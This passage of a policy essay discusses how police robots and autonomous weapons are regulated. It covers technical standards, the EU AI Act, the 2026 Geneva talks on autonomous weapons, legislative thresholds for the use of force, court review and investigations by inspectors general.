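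Existing technical standards do little to set these thresholds. NIST has helped develop standard tests for emergency robots, which measure abilities such as climbing stairs and capturing clear camera images. Those tests are useful to a bomb squad but don't measure how often an operator mistakes a phone for a gun. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, an international safety standard for robots that work close to people, excluded military and "public force" robots. An engineer can borrow methods from such standards, but a seller who says a police robot "meets international standards" may be referring only to a standard for one part, such as the battery.

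The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further on measurement. It covers the police, though it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Makers of "high-risk" systems will have to state the systems' accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them, with attention to automation bias. The list of high-risk police uses includes some face recognition and software that judges the reliability of evidence, but it doesn't name gun detectors, so their position is less clear. The Act also tightly restricts live face recognition by police in public places. It leaves decisions about when a robot may use force to national law and the human-rights standards that govern officers.

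### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International negotiations on "killer robots" are about war. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss weapons that can select and kill a target without a human making the final decision. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises reports by Reuters, The Guardian and others, says the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The chair had wanted them to negotiate a binding protocol, and nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The instrument may therefore carry no legal obligations. Valori's *Salta l’accordo sulle armi autonome* calls the talks a failure that leaves individual states to fill the gap.

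Even a strong agreement would probably not cover an ordinary police siege, because the convention applies to armed conflicts and expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. It might cover Haiti's drone strikes if the fighting with the gangs is intense and organised enough to count as an armed conflict. It would not cover the Dallas robot, both because the standoff was not an armed conflict and because people made every decision.

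Rules for war don't automatically apply to policing, and they are sometimes stricter than the rules for police. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it for riot control. Governments could likewise ban their armies from using autonomous weapons without restricting their police. National and state legislatures will have to regulate police robots themselves, and they shouldn't wait for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

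### Judging the case

The operator, with a supervisor who has evidence of his own, has to judge whether the dark object in a man's hand is a phone, because no legislature or laboratory can decide that in advance. But the people judging a case shouldn't be able to lower the threshold while they are judging it. A commander could demand more certainty than the law requires, for example because a child may be in the next room. To accept less, he would have to rely on an exception legislators had already written, such as one for hostages, and record his reasons.

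Legislatures also need to define emergency exceptions carefully. "Imminent threat" in the Massachusetts bill could mean a man aiming at a hostage or a man who might come to the window within the hour. If a legislature leaves the phrase undefined, the commander must again weigh the harms himself, when he is under the most pressure to act.

Courts are more independent than anyone in the department and can review the decision later, but they are slow. Sonoma County, California, began using drones to enforce its building and land-use rules in 2019. The ACLU of Northern California later found that officials had made hundreds of aerial searches of private property without warrants. It sued in 2025, and the county settled in 2026, agreeing to get a warrant or the resident's consent before inspecting homes, according to World Journal. The settlement protects future residents, but if a lawsuit over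 an armed robot took as long, a faulty practice would stay in use until the case ended.

An outside investigator can work faster than a court. Maryland's inspector general for education reconstructed how a cancelled alert still led police in Baltimore County to point guns at Taki Allen, without anyone having to win a lawsuit first. A similar official could examine every use of force by a police robot, along with a sample of cases in which operators decided against force, and send the findings to whoever measures the error rate.
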